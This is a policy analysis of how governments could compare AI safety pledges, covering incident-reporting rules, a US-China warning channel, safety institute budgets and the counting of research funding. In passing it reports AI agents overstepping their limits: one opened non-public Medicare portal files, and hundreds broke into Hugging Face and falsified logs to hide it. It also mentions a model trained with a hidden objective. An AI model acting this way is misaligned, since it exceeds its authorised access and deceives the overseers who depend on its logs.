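Near misses are valuable because they happen far more often than disasters and can have the same causes. But a law that made developers report all of them could overwhelm the regulator. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and in one of every 10,000 tasks an agent tries something it has no permission to do, the company would file 100 reports a day.

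*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses thresholds for mandatory reporting and channels for voluntary reporting. Using both is a sensible compromise for AI. Developers would have to report serious harm and could report near misses voluntarily, perhaps in monthly batches.

### When the clock starts

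| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What starts the clock | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD framework | Anyone | Whichever body adopts it | None | Nothing | Voluntary, published in 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Authority in the country where it happened | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Awareness of the incident; sooner if the provider establishes a likely causal link | December 2027 or August 2028 |
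| EU AI Act, models posing systemic risk | Provider | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories | The same | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Awareness that the model was involved | Voluntary, since August 2025 |
| California | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovery | January 2026 |
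| New York | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | January 2027 |
| China | Network operator | Provincial internet regulator, or sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours, or 1 for critical infrastructure | Discovery | November 2025 |

The amendments of July 2026 postponed the EU's rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. Both American states also require incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury to be reported within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police.

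Suppose a model contributes to a death on 1 March. Its developer hears of the death on 10 March, first has good reason to suspect the model on 20 March and confirms the link on 5 April. State C's 72-hour deadline would be 4 March if counted from the death, 13 March if counted from awareness of it, 23 March from reasonable suspicion and 8 April from confirmation, a range of five weeks.

A longer deadline can also end sooner if it starts running earlier. New York's 72 hours, which run from reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, would end on 23 March. The EU's ten days for high-risk systems would end on 20 March if the developer counts as aware of the incident once it hears of the death.

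Under New York's wording, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes it, the reporting clock starts once a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't reached a conclusion. This prevents a developer from delaying its report by investigating slowly, as it could if the clock started at confirmation. It is also fairer than starting the clock when the harm happens, since nobody can report what they don't know about.

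Fast reports are often incomplete or wrong, so rules also need to provide for corrections. California and New York let developers file amended reports. The Code of Practice goes further and calls for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

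The table applies each rule to the case. The deadlines depend on which day in August OpenAI found out, so the table gives the range of deadlines for discovery dates from 1 to 31 August.

| Rule | Would the case count? | Latest date for a report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD | As a hazard at least; as an incident if it breached privacy rights | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, since the rules aren't yet in force and a general-purpose agent isn't automatically high-risk | 16 August to 15 September, if they had applied |
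| EU Code of Practice | Perhaps, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August to 5 September |
| California | Only if the agent also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk | 16 August to 15 September |
| New York | As in California, but the law wasn't in force | 4 August to 3 September, if it had been |
| China | Only if the portal had been Chinese and the damage large enough | Within hours of the portal's operator finding out |

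None of the laws clearly required a report. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is the strongest candidate, but a lawyer could argue that opening some files was not a "serious" breach, or that the Code didn't cover the model if OpenAI had not yet released it. New York's earlier definition might have come closer to covering the case because the agent may have acted without a user's request, but the event would also have had to suggest a risk of critical harm.

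Even if the rules had applied, they would not have limited how long OpenAI took to notice. The company took between 44 and 74 days to find out, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia. A deadline that runs from discovery covers only the second period, so a developer that monitors its agents badly can still meet it. Governments should require developers to report both when an incident happened and when they discovered it, so that the public could see both delays.

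Australia could have remained uninformed even if OpenAI had met every deadline in the table, because a report under the Code would have gone to Brussels and one under California's law to an office near Sacramento. The Californian law, as published on Counsel Stack, lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. The information sharing and early warning promised in the Paris Call might help if its signatories specify what they will share.

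### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described the original proposal as an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. The final texts are less specific. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" in almost identical words, except that the Americans called the technology "SI", for super intelligence. Infocom (2026) notes that the White House gave no start date and left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share.

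Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent opened files on a Chinese health portal without authorisation, Triolo's trigger would require a warning, but Chan's probably would not.

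Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and neither has a complete one. Without a comprehensive federal law, the US government would depend on reports that companies volunteered or California passed on. China's cybersecurity rules require fast reporting, but they are aimed at operators whose own networks are harmed. They would not clearly require a Chinese developer to report that its agent had broken into a computer in the United States.

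The channel was still not operating by mid-November, according to VOA (2026), and the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said they would use talks around the Shenzhen summit to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the Chinese account, the two sides would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The main AI result, which Bessent announced the next day, was an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Neither government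 has explained how this would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. None of these reports gives an opening date for the incident channel. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The two governments may not want to go much further. After the September summit, Trump said he was "not looking to open it up" because America was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But a warning could give the time, the systems affected, and whether the agent was still running, without revealing how a model works.

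The governments could make the channel checkable without publishing any warnings. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow send test messages every hour. American and Chinese officials could promise to name a contact on each side, keep staff available around the clock and test the channel every week. They could report each year how many tests succeeded.

### More reports can mean fewer incidents

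It is tempting to judge countries by the number of incidents they record, but the number depends on how well they look:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of those reported

Suppose State L has 100 incidents a year. Its developers detect 20% of them and report half of those, so the government records 10. State M has 40 incidents, but its developers detect 90% and report three-quarters of those, so it records 27. M looks almost three times as dangerous as L, even though it has fewer than half as many incidents.

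Aviation shows how large this effect can be. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase came from controllers reporting mistakes they had previously kept to themselves.

*Trends in healthcare incident reporting* (Hutchinson and colleagues, 2009) found that English acute hospitals with higher reporting rates tended to do better on measures of safety culture. Reporting rates had no apparent relationship with death rates. Staff at hospitals with many reports probably felt able to speak up.

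Incident counts also depend on what people treat as a single incident. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. One regulator might record that as a single incident and another as nearly 700.

Governments should therefore avoid pledging to reduce the number of reports. Death counts are safer to compare because deaths are hard to hide, though investigators may disagree about whether AI caused them. Another useful measure is the share of serious incidents that developers reported before anyone else did. California could calculate this share because the Cal OES California Cybersecurity Integration Center portal accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. If outsiders were first to report most serious incidents, that would show that developers'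 monitoring was poor, however few incidents there were.

### Which fields would let governments merge their reports?

The OECD also has a standard form for describing incidents, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The form has 29 fields, chosen from 88 in four existing frameworks and databases. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the four sources, and the other 19 filled gaps.

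The form has only seven compulsory fields: a title, a description, the AI system's role, details of the person submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and the type of harm. Severity runs from hazard to disaster, so the same form can cover near misses and serious incidents. Governments could use it to put Californian and European reports on the same scale, even though the two laws have different thresholds.

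But the compulsory fields aren't enough to tell whether two reports describe the same event. Governments also need several fields that are optional or missing. The table compares the OECD's form with the information that California and New York require by law. IRMI lists New York's four items, which match California's.

| Field | OECD form | California and New York | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
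| Date of the incident | Optional | Required | Finding duplicates |
| Country where it happened | Optional | Not listed | Attribution and warning the right government |
| Developer or deployer | Optional | Not listed | Finding duplicates |
| Model and version | Optional | Not listed | Finding duplicates and repeated faults |
| Severity and type of harm | Required | Not listed | Comparing different thresholds |
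| Number of people harmed | Optional | Not listed | Comparing scale |
| Whether the model was in internal use | Missing | Required | Covering unreleased models |
| Date of discovery | Missing | Not listed | Measuring detection and reporting delays |
| Shared incident number | Missing | Not listed | Counting each event once |

The date of discovery and the shared number matter most for pledges. Without the date of discovery, nobody can use the form to check a promise to report within 72 hours. A developer may also have to report the same event to California, New York and the EU, and governments will count it several times if the reports don't share a number.

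Readers won't be able to correct the double counting from the states' published yearly reports, because California's will contain only anonymised, aggregated information that doesn't show which incidents also appear in New York's. California's first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's will follow a year later.

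If governments used the same number for each incident, they could count incidents accurately without identifying any company. The first government to receive a report would assign the number, and the developer would give that number to every other government it notified. The missing fields would not require a new framework, because Perset and colleagues expect some users to adapt theirs, for example by making more fields compulsory.

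State C could then improve its pledge with little effort: "Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that their model was involved. They must use the OECD form and add the dates when the incident happened and when they discovered it. We will warn any affected government within 24 hours of receiving the report."

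## How can the capacity of national AI safety institutes be compared?

A government that receives an incident report needs staff who can understand it, and one that promises to test models needs an institute able to run the tests. The Seoul Declaration of 2024 asked only for institutes to exist, not for them to be any good. Capacity could mean at least eight things:

- **Budget:** the money the institute can spend in a year.
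- **Technical staff:** people who can design and run evaluations, as opposed to policy and office staff.
- **Computing power:** chips to run large models and train small ones.
- **Model access:** the chance to examine models before release, ideally without safeguards.
- **Legal powers:** the right to demand access or information, or to delay a release.
- **Security clearance:** staff who may see classified material, such as intelligence on how attackers work.
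- **Independence:** freedom to publish findings that embarrass ministers or developers.
- **Published output:** evaluations, tools and research that others can use.

One kind of capacity often can't replace another. An institute with £60 million but no access to models before release can test only models that are already public.

### What eleven governments have set up

The table covers the first four items, which are the easiest to count. The British and Australian sums come from budget documents. The American sum comes from a newspaper column, Mint's *AI oversight*, and the Canadian sum is what the government announced in 2024. A dash means that the table has no figure, though the government may have published one.

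| | Form | Money | Staff | Computing | Access to unreleased models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Part of the science ministry | £60m for 2026/27, plus a share of £120m | Over 100 technical | Priority on public supercomputers | By agreement |
| United States | Part of the Commerce Department | $10m a year | — | — | By agreement |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission | — | Over 125 of all kinds in 2025 | — | — |
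| Japan | Hosted by a government IT agency | — | — | — | — |
| South Korea | Hosted by a state research institute | — | About 30 planned at launch | — | — |
| Singapore | Hosted by a university | — | — | — | — |
| Canada | Part of the industry ministry | C$50m over five years | — | — | — |
| France | Network of four existing bodies | — | — | — | — |
| Australia | Part of the industry ministry | A$10.5m for 2026/27 | — | — | None to Anthropic's Mythos by April 2026 |
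| India | Hub with partner universities and laboratories | — | — | — | — |
| China | Network of existing institutes and universities | — | — | — | — |

The available staff figures are not comparable. The EU figure includes lawyers and administrators, and much of the AI Office's work is unrelated to testing dangerous models.

Legal powers are harder to tabulate because a body other than the institute often holds them. The EU's AI Office can both evaluate models and enforce the law, but in China the internet regulator decides whether a chatbot may launch. The Chinese state could therefore have power over AI even if its network of institutes had none. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out that Britain leads on coordinating safety work but lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape the market.

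Even the best-documented institute's independence is unclear. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute would separate from the government and become an arm's-length body. The institute's website still describes it as an organisation within the science ministry, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. These ties probably help the institute influence policy, but they could make it harder to publish something the prime minister dislikes.

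### Tracing two budgets

Budget plans from Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), give the country's institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, the last £60 million will buy about 6% less than the first. People often quote £66 million a year for Britain and about a sixteenth of that for Australia, but the British figure is right only for 2025/26.

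In October 2026 the British government added £120 million to its safety institute's budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this sum, although it gives one for the AI Economics Institute, which will get £23 million over three years. The £120 million would raise the safety institute's budget to £100 million a year if spread over three years, or to £80 million a year if spread over six.

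Australia's December 2025 budget update provides A$29.8 million over four years for its AI safety institute, and A$7.9 million a year after that. The industry department, DISR, gave the Senate the same total. According to a DISR transcript, its minister, Tim Ayres, had described the institute as a commitment Australia made in Seoul in May 2024, so the money came about nineteen months after the promise.

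The ratio between the two countries depends on the year. Recent market rates imply about A$2.07 to the pound. (This combines an Australian conversion from December 2025 with one for the £120 million in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so it is approximate.) Leaving out the new British money gives:

| Financial year | Britain | Australia | Britain's budget as a multiple of Australia's |
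| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025/26 | £66m | A$3.6m | 38 |
| 2026/27 | £60m | A$10.5m | 12 |
| 2027/28 | £60m | A$7.8m | 16 |
| 2028/29 | £60m | A$8.0m | 16 |

The claim that Britain spends sixteen times as much as Australia appears in an Australian MP's article in Pearls and Irritations, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*. The MP gives Australia's funding as A$30 million over four years, so the calculation probably used four-year totals. At two Australian dollars to the pound, Britain's £240 million is A$480 million, or sixteen times A$30 million. The comparison is fair, though the British funding period starts a year later. The ratio doesn't match the £66 million figure, which is about eighteen times Australia's yearly average.

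### How budgets mislead

#### Totals for several years

Funding totals are easy to mistake for annual sums. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* reported that the Australian institute would get almost A$30 million a year for four years, about four times the true amount. If that were right, Britain would be spending only four times as much as Australia.

Mint's column gives Britain's £240 million, its £66 million a year and America's $10 million a year within two sentences. Comparing the £240 million with the $10 million suggests that Britain spends 32 times as much as the United States, but the ratio is about eight using £60 million a year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* mentions the £240 million in an article that opens with a different, three-year sum, so a reader could also divide the £240 million by three and get £80 million a year.

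#### Computing power in kind

The British institute has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. This sum can't sensibly be added to its budget, because the machines last for years and other researchers use them too, but ignoring the access would also distort comparisons. Suppose State N's institute has £30 million and free use of a supercomputer, while State O's has £45 million but must rent the same computing for £20 million. O's budget is 50% larger, but after paying for computing it has £25 million left for everything else, while N has £30 million.

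Governments could report the chip-hours that an institute used and what they would have cost to rent. Credits from AI companies need to be reported separately, because a testing body that took them would partly depend on the companies it was testing for its capacity. HM Treasury has announced up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside £100 million from the government, for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the safety institute.

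#### Borrowed and bought-in staff

If a university lends an institute twenty researchers and keeps paying them, they will appear in the staff count but not in the budget. An institute also pays contractors from its budget without counting them as staff. For example, DSIT's tender *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* sought an outside organisation for research and evaluation, whose employees would not join the British institute's hundred or so technical staff.

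#### Networks and neighbouring bodies

France built its institute from four existing bodies without creating a new legal entity. One of them, the computer science institute Inria, has thousands of employees, most of whom don't work on AI safety. A headcount would greatly overstate France's capacity if it included all of Inria, and greatly understate it if it included only the people who coordinate the network. It would be better to count the time staff spend on AI safety. For example, sixty researchers who each spend a quarter of their week on it would count as fifteen full-time staff.

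A country can also have capacity outside its institute. Britain's 2026 budget gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The American figure of $10 million similarly excludes the National Security Agency's classified tests.

### Adjusting the figures

Analysts usually adjust budgets before comparing countries, but each adjustment measures something different. The table uses the 2026/27 budgets without the extra £120 million. Australia's staff numbers and all the model counts are invented.

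| Measure | Britain | Australia | Who is ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget at market exchange rates | £60m | £5.1m | Britain, 12 to 1 |
| Budget at purchasing power, in US dollars | $86m | $7.5m | Britain, 11 to 1 |
| Budget per resident | 86p | 18p | Britain, 5 to 1 |
| Per technical employee, if Australia has 20 | £600,000 | £250,000 | Britain |
| Per technical employee, if Australia has 5 | £600,000 | £1m | Australia |
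| Per frontier model on sale, with 30 in each country | £2m | £170,000 | Britain, 12 to 1 |
| Per frontier model by the country's own companies, with 15 British and 1 Australian | £4m | £5.1m | Australia |

Adjusting for purchasing power accounts for price differences between countries. Roughly £0.70 in Britain or A$1.40 in Australia buys what a dollar buys in the United States. These rates are close to market exchange rates, so the adjustment hardly changes this comparison. It would matter a great deal for India, where a given sum buys about four times as much as market rates suggest. The adjustment suits office rent and ordinary salaries, but not advanced chips, which cost about the same everywhere, or the salaries of researchers who could take a job in San Francisco.

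Money per technical employee is a bad measure for ranking institutes because an institute can raise its score by cutting technical staff. Australia would rank above Britain if it employed eight or fewer technical staff. A very low ratio is still a useful warning that the staff may have little money for computing.

An institute's budget per model depends on how models are attributed to countries. If models are counted in the home country of the developer's ultimate parent company, Britain and Australia might both have none, and the ratio would be undefined. If models are counted wherever they are sold, both countries have nearly the same list, so the ratio adds nothing to a comparison of budgets.

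The plain budget at market rates is the best of these measures for judging what an institute can do, provided that readers also see any free computing it gets. A thorough test of a model costs about the same in a country of 28 million people as in one of 70 million. The budget per resident is better for judging effort, as is NATO's measure of defence spending as a percentage of GDP. Australia's budget is about a fifth of Britain's per resident and about a twelfth in total.

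### The international network and its members' mandates

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They planned to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to help countries with less expertise take part. In late 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

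The new name drops "safety" and describes a technical activity. The change was partly political, since two leading members had already dropped the word from their own names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gained a criminal misuse team and closer ties to the national security community, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

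The narrower focus makes some comparisons easier. Two institutes can disagree about what "safe" means and still check whether they get the same score from the same test. But the members' domestic mandates still differ widely. Britain's institute tests frontier models and researches how to control them. According to Australia's budget papers, its institute's job is to monitor and respond to AI risks and support other agencies and regulators, while the AI Office enforces a law.

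Comparing total budgets lumps together spending on different jobs. Suppose Australia spends A$4 million of its A$10.5 million on advising regulators, and Britain spends £1 million of its £60 million on the same thing. Australia would then spend almost twice as much as Britain on advice, but still far less on testing. An Australian institute that tested no frontier models might be doing what its government set it up to do. If the network's members published their spending and staff by function, outsiders could compare each function separately.

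### Measuring output instead

Institutes could be compared by what they produce, such as the number of models tested before release or flaws found and fixed. Unlike a comparison of budgets, this would identify an institute that spent £60 million and produced very little.

Comparing institutes by their output is difficult because developers control much of it. The Australian MP argues that Britain's institute gets early access to models because of its funding, and that Australia's institute had no chance to test Mythos. Money probably helps, since developers have little reason to share an unreleased model with people who can't tell them anything useful about it. But the British institute still lost access for 17 days in September 2026. Its staff were no less capable during that time, yet a count of models tested would have fallen.

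As with published findings, the number of models an institute has tested should be compared with a total, in this case the number developers offered it. If one institute tested nine of the twelve models it was offered and another tested both of its two, the first had more access and did more work, but it also had to turn three models away.

Institutes are harder to compare by the number of flaws they find, because that number also depends on how careful the developer was. An institute could do equally good work on two models and find forty flaws in a careless developer's and five in a careful developer's. The developer then decides whether to fix them. Some of the most valuable advice is also private, because the British institute works with companies on decisions that the public may never hear about.

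A fairer method is to give every institute the same problem. Medical laboratories are already compared this way. An outside body sends them identical samples whose contents it knows, then compares their answers. The network could plant twenty flaws in an openly available model, give each institute ten days to find them, and count how many each one finds. Institutes would not have to rely on a developer for access to the model.

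Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025 with a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams discovered the objective. The fourth could only query the model, without access to its weights or training data. An exercise for comparing institutes should therefore give them all the same access, or it will measure access again. It would also have to change each year, and it would not measure whether an institute could persuade a developer to delay a release.

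### Does every country need the same capacity?

Giving every institute equal capacity would be expensive and wasteful. Suppose ten countries each want to cover four kinds of risk, and a competent team for one risk costs £3 million a year. If every country covers all four, they need forty teams, which cost £120 million a year. If they share the work, with two countries covering each risk so that they can check each other, they need eight teams, which cost £24 million. Australia's £5.1 million would pay for one team and leave about £2 million for work at home.

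A serious weakness of specialisation is that a country must trust its partners to share what they find. A government that relied on British tests would have had none during those 17 days in September. Classified results may never reach allies. Assigning two countries to each risk helps, but not if both depend on access that the US government can interrupt.

Countries also cannot borrow some kinds of capacity from one another. When an OpenAI agent opened files on Australia's Medicare portal, somebody in Canberra had to understand what had happened, find out which systems it had reached and warn their operators. Every country needs a few people who can do that, a contact at each major developer and enough expertise to judge another institute's report. A small institute that met this minimum and was excellent at one kind of test would contribute more than one with the same budget that did four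 kinds badly, but a ranking by budget would not show the difference.

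## What should count as public spending on AI safety research?

Besides running an institute, a government can pay universities, companies and charities for AI safety research, as State B promised to do with its £100 million. The amount given under such a pledge can still be disputed, even though money seems the natural unit because anyone can add it up and convert it between currencies. Governments use money to measure climate finance, and they still disagree about how much rich countries have given.

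### The pledge of $100 billion a year

In paragraph 8 of the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), developed countries promised developing countries "new and additional resources" approaching $30 billion over 2010 to 2012. They also committed to a goal of "mobilizing jointly" $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources.

"Mobilizing" let governments count money they had attracted from others, and "jointly" meant that no country owed a particular share. It is also unclear whether the money had to be new. The paragraph begins with a promise of "new and additional" funding and repeats the phrase for the $30 billion, but not for the $100 billion.

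The OECD has tracked the larger goal since 2015. By its count, rich countries missed the goal in 2020 and 2021 and have exceeded it every year since (*Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal*, 2026). The charity Oxfam puts the real value at about a third of the official total or less. Its latest figures come from *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026), and its figure for 2022 comes from Oxfam and CARE's *Climate Finance Shadow Report*, which used a slightly different method.

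| Year | OECD | Oxfam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $115.9bn | $28bn to $35bn |
| 2023 | $132.8bn | $31bn to $42.5bn |
| 2024 | $136.7bn | $32.5bn to $44.5bn |

Kowalzig and colleagues measure the financial effort donors made to support climate action rather than the sums donors reported, so they are not accusing the OECD of making mistakes.

India had gone much further in 2015. The OECD had just estimated climate finance for 2014 at $62 billion. *Climate Change Finance, Analysis of a Recent OECD Report* (2015), from India's Ministry of Finance, a discussion paper that does not necessarily represent the government's views, cut this to less than $1 billion in four steps:

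| Step | What remains | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the total | $31bn | Agencies label their own projects and tend to exaggerate |
| Convert loans and guarantees to grant equivalents | $5.2bn | Borrowers have to repay loans |
| Remove money diverted from other aid | $3bn | The money should be new |
| Count payments, not commitments | Under $1bn | Projects take five to seven years to pay out |

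These estimates are rough, and some of the steps are weak, but each one concerns a choice that governments would also face with AI safety money.

### Loans and donated computing

When a rich country lends $100 million for a climate project, the OECD counts $100 million. Its critics prefer the grant equivalent, which subtracts what the borrower will pay back:

grant equivalent = amount lent − present value of repayments

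Suppose the loan is interest-free and is repaid in full after ten years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the repayment is worth about $61 million today (100 ÷ 1.05¹⁰), so the grant equivalent is $39 million. At 3%, the grant equivalent is $26 million. If the borrower pays the market rate of interest, it is zero.

The choice between counting loans at face value and counting only their grant equivalent explains most of the gap between Oxfam's and the OECD's climate finance figures. Eurodad, a European network that campaigns on debt, reports in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* that loans made up 67% of public climate finance in 2024. Among multilateral lenders such as the World Bank, the share was 90%, and only about a quarter of those loans were on better terms than the market offers. Countries may report grant equivalents under the Paris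 Agreement but don't have to, which Kowalzig and colleagues blame on resistance from developed countries.

A pledge that is supposed to show effort should count a loan at its grant equivalent, which measures what the donor gave up. Face value has some merit as a measure of the money available for projects, since the borrower gets the whole $100 million to build with and might not have found it elsewhere.

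AI safety research runs mostly on grants, but some support comes as donated computing power, which can be valued in several ways. Suppose a cloud company gives researchers 10 million chip-hours. The gift is worth £40 million at a list price of £4 an hour, but only £10 million at the £1 an hour that large customers might pay. If the researchers use only half the hours before they expire, the gift is worth £5 million at the lower price. It might cost the company almost nothing if the chips would otherwise have stood idle.

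A minister could call Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab a £300 million programme by adding the companies' model credits, worth up to £200 million at list price, to the government's £100 million. If the credits were valued at a quarter of list price, the total would be £150 million at most. The public would pay £100 million in either case. The fairest rule is to count only the computing that researchers used, at the price a large customer would have paid.

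### New money and relabelled money

Additionality is the requirement that pledged money be new, not existing money under another label. India's economists pointed out that total aid from rich countries was about $135 billion in both 2013 and 2014, while reported climate finance rose from $52 billion to $62 billion. They concluded that donors were diverting money from other kinds of aid. Some of the increase probably did come from other aid, but the climate total also included private investment and bank loans that don't count as aid, so it could have grown without any diversion.

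The OECD did not try to measure how much spending was new, which would have required a baseline. A government could compare its spending with the previous year's, with spending in the year before the pledge, or with what it would have spent without the pledge, which nobody can observe.

A ministry could easily relabel an existing grant for "reliable machine learning" as a safety grant without anyone changing the research. But counting only new money would be unfair to governments that started early. Suppose State Q raises its annual spending on safety research from £80 million to £100 million, while State R goes from nothing to £40 million. R has added twice as much as Q but still spends less than half as much. Governments should publish both the total and the increase since a fixed year, such as 2025.

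### Projects with more than one purpose

A new dam might provide electricity, drinking water and protection from floods, and only some of that is climate action. Donors label such projects with "Rio markers". A project scores 2 if climate is its principal objective, 1 if climate is a significant but secondary one, and 0 otherwise. Many countries use these scores to set their own percentages of a project's cost to report as climate finance. Canada and New Zealand count 30% of a project that scores 1 on a single climate marker. A $10 million project of this kind would add $3 million to Canada's total, but $5 million to that of a country that counts half.

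India's Ministry of Finance tested the World Bank's climate labels by searching project titles and summaries for relevant words. The bank had reported $9.4 billion of climate lending for 2014. The ministry found $3.4 billion with a generous list of words and $0.6 billion with a strict one. These results show how much the total depends on what counts as climate lending. They don't prove that the bank exaggerated threefold, because a word search will miss relevant projects with badly written summaries.

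AI projects, too, often combine safety research with other work. A hospital might get £10 million to make a diagnostic system more accurate and less likely to fail on unusual patients. The government would add £3 million to its safety spending total if it counted 30% of the project as safety research, and £10 million if it counted all of it.

### Private money

The OECD's 2024 climate finance total includes $101.6 billion of public money and $30.5 billion of private money, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). The remaining $4.6 billion or so is export credits, which help companies in rich countries sell abroad.

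The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* counts private money only if public finance mobilised it, for example when a government guarantee persuades a bank to lend. If several public bodies back the same project, each counts only its share. The total leaves out private money that flows because of a public policy or without any government involvement. India objected that the OECD had treated private investment alongside a government as evidence that the government had mobilised it. If a bank would have financed a wind farm anyway, the government did not mobilise that money.

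Under the OECD's rule, a government couldn't claim safety spending that a law requires of Anthropic or OpenAI. It could claim a company's contribution to a joint fund, though the company might have moved the money from its own safety budget. Britain's AI Security Institute runs such a fund, the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI, so the public part was £21.4 million at most. Listing company money in a separate column would avoid most of the argument over whether to count it.

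### Promises and payments

By June 2015 donors had pledged $32 billion to 17 special climate funds. They had deposited $17 billion of it, and the funds had committed about $14 billion to projects but paid out only $2.2 billion. Any of these four figures could correctly be given as the amount of money the funds had, and a government will naturally prefer to cite the amount pledged because it is the largest.

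The last step in India's calculation, from $3 billion to less than $1 billion, counts the delay between commitment and payment as a permanent loss. Suppose donors commit $3 billion every year and each year's projects pay out evenly over six years. Donors will pay only $0.5 billion in the first year, but by the sixth they will be paying $0.5 billion for each of six years' projects, or $3 billion in total. Payments fall well short of commitments when a programme is new or growing fast, or when donors break their promises.

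OpenAI may have broken its pledge of computing power for safety research. In July 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. A government that pledges a five-year programme should report each year how much it has announced, contracted and paid.

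### What the $300 billion goal settled

In November 2024, in Baku, governments set a climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, "with developed country Parties taking the lead". The UNFCCC's *New collective quantified goal on climate finance* (2024) also calls on everyone, public and private, to raise the total to $1.3 trillion a year. A UN committee will report on progress every two years from 2028.

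Countries have mostly settled how to count money from multilateral development banks. According to the text, they intend to count everything these banks lend or mobilise for climate projects. Under the old goal, the OECD counted only the share that came from developed countries. The new rule also includes money that countries such as China provide through the banks (Fortune, 2024).

The change makes the goal easier to reach. In 2024 the OECD left out $20.8 billion of the banks' own finance and $6.6 billion of private money because it attributed them to developing countries. The new rule would have raised the 2024 total from $137 billion to about $164 billion with no additional spending.

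Most of the other disputes remain. Kowalzig and colleagues point out that nobody has decided how much of the $300 billion developed countries must provide themselves, or whether voluntary payments from one developing country to another count towards it. Governments acknowledged a need for grants in the text, but it still doesn't require grant equivalents or new money. They set up a two-year work programme on finance at the 2025 climate summit in Brazil, but the Wuppertal Institute's *COP30 Report* concludes that it will still be difficult to hold developed countries to their share.

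### Where safety research ends

The boundary of AI safety research is much less clear than that of climate finance, because making a model safer often also makes it more useful. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, began as alignment research and helped turn language models into commercial products.

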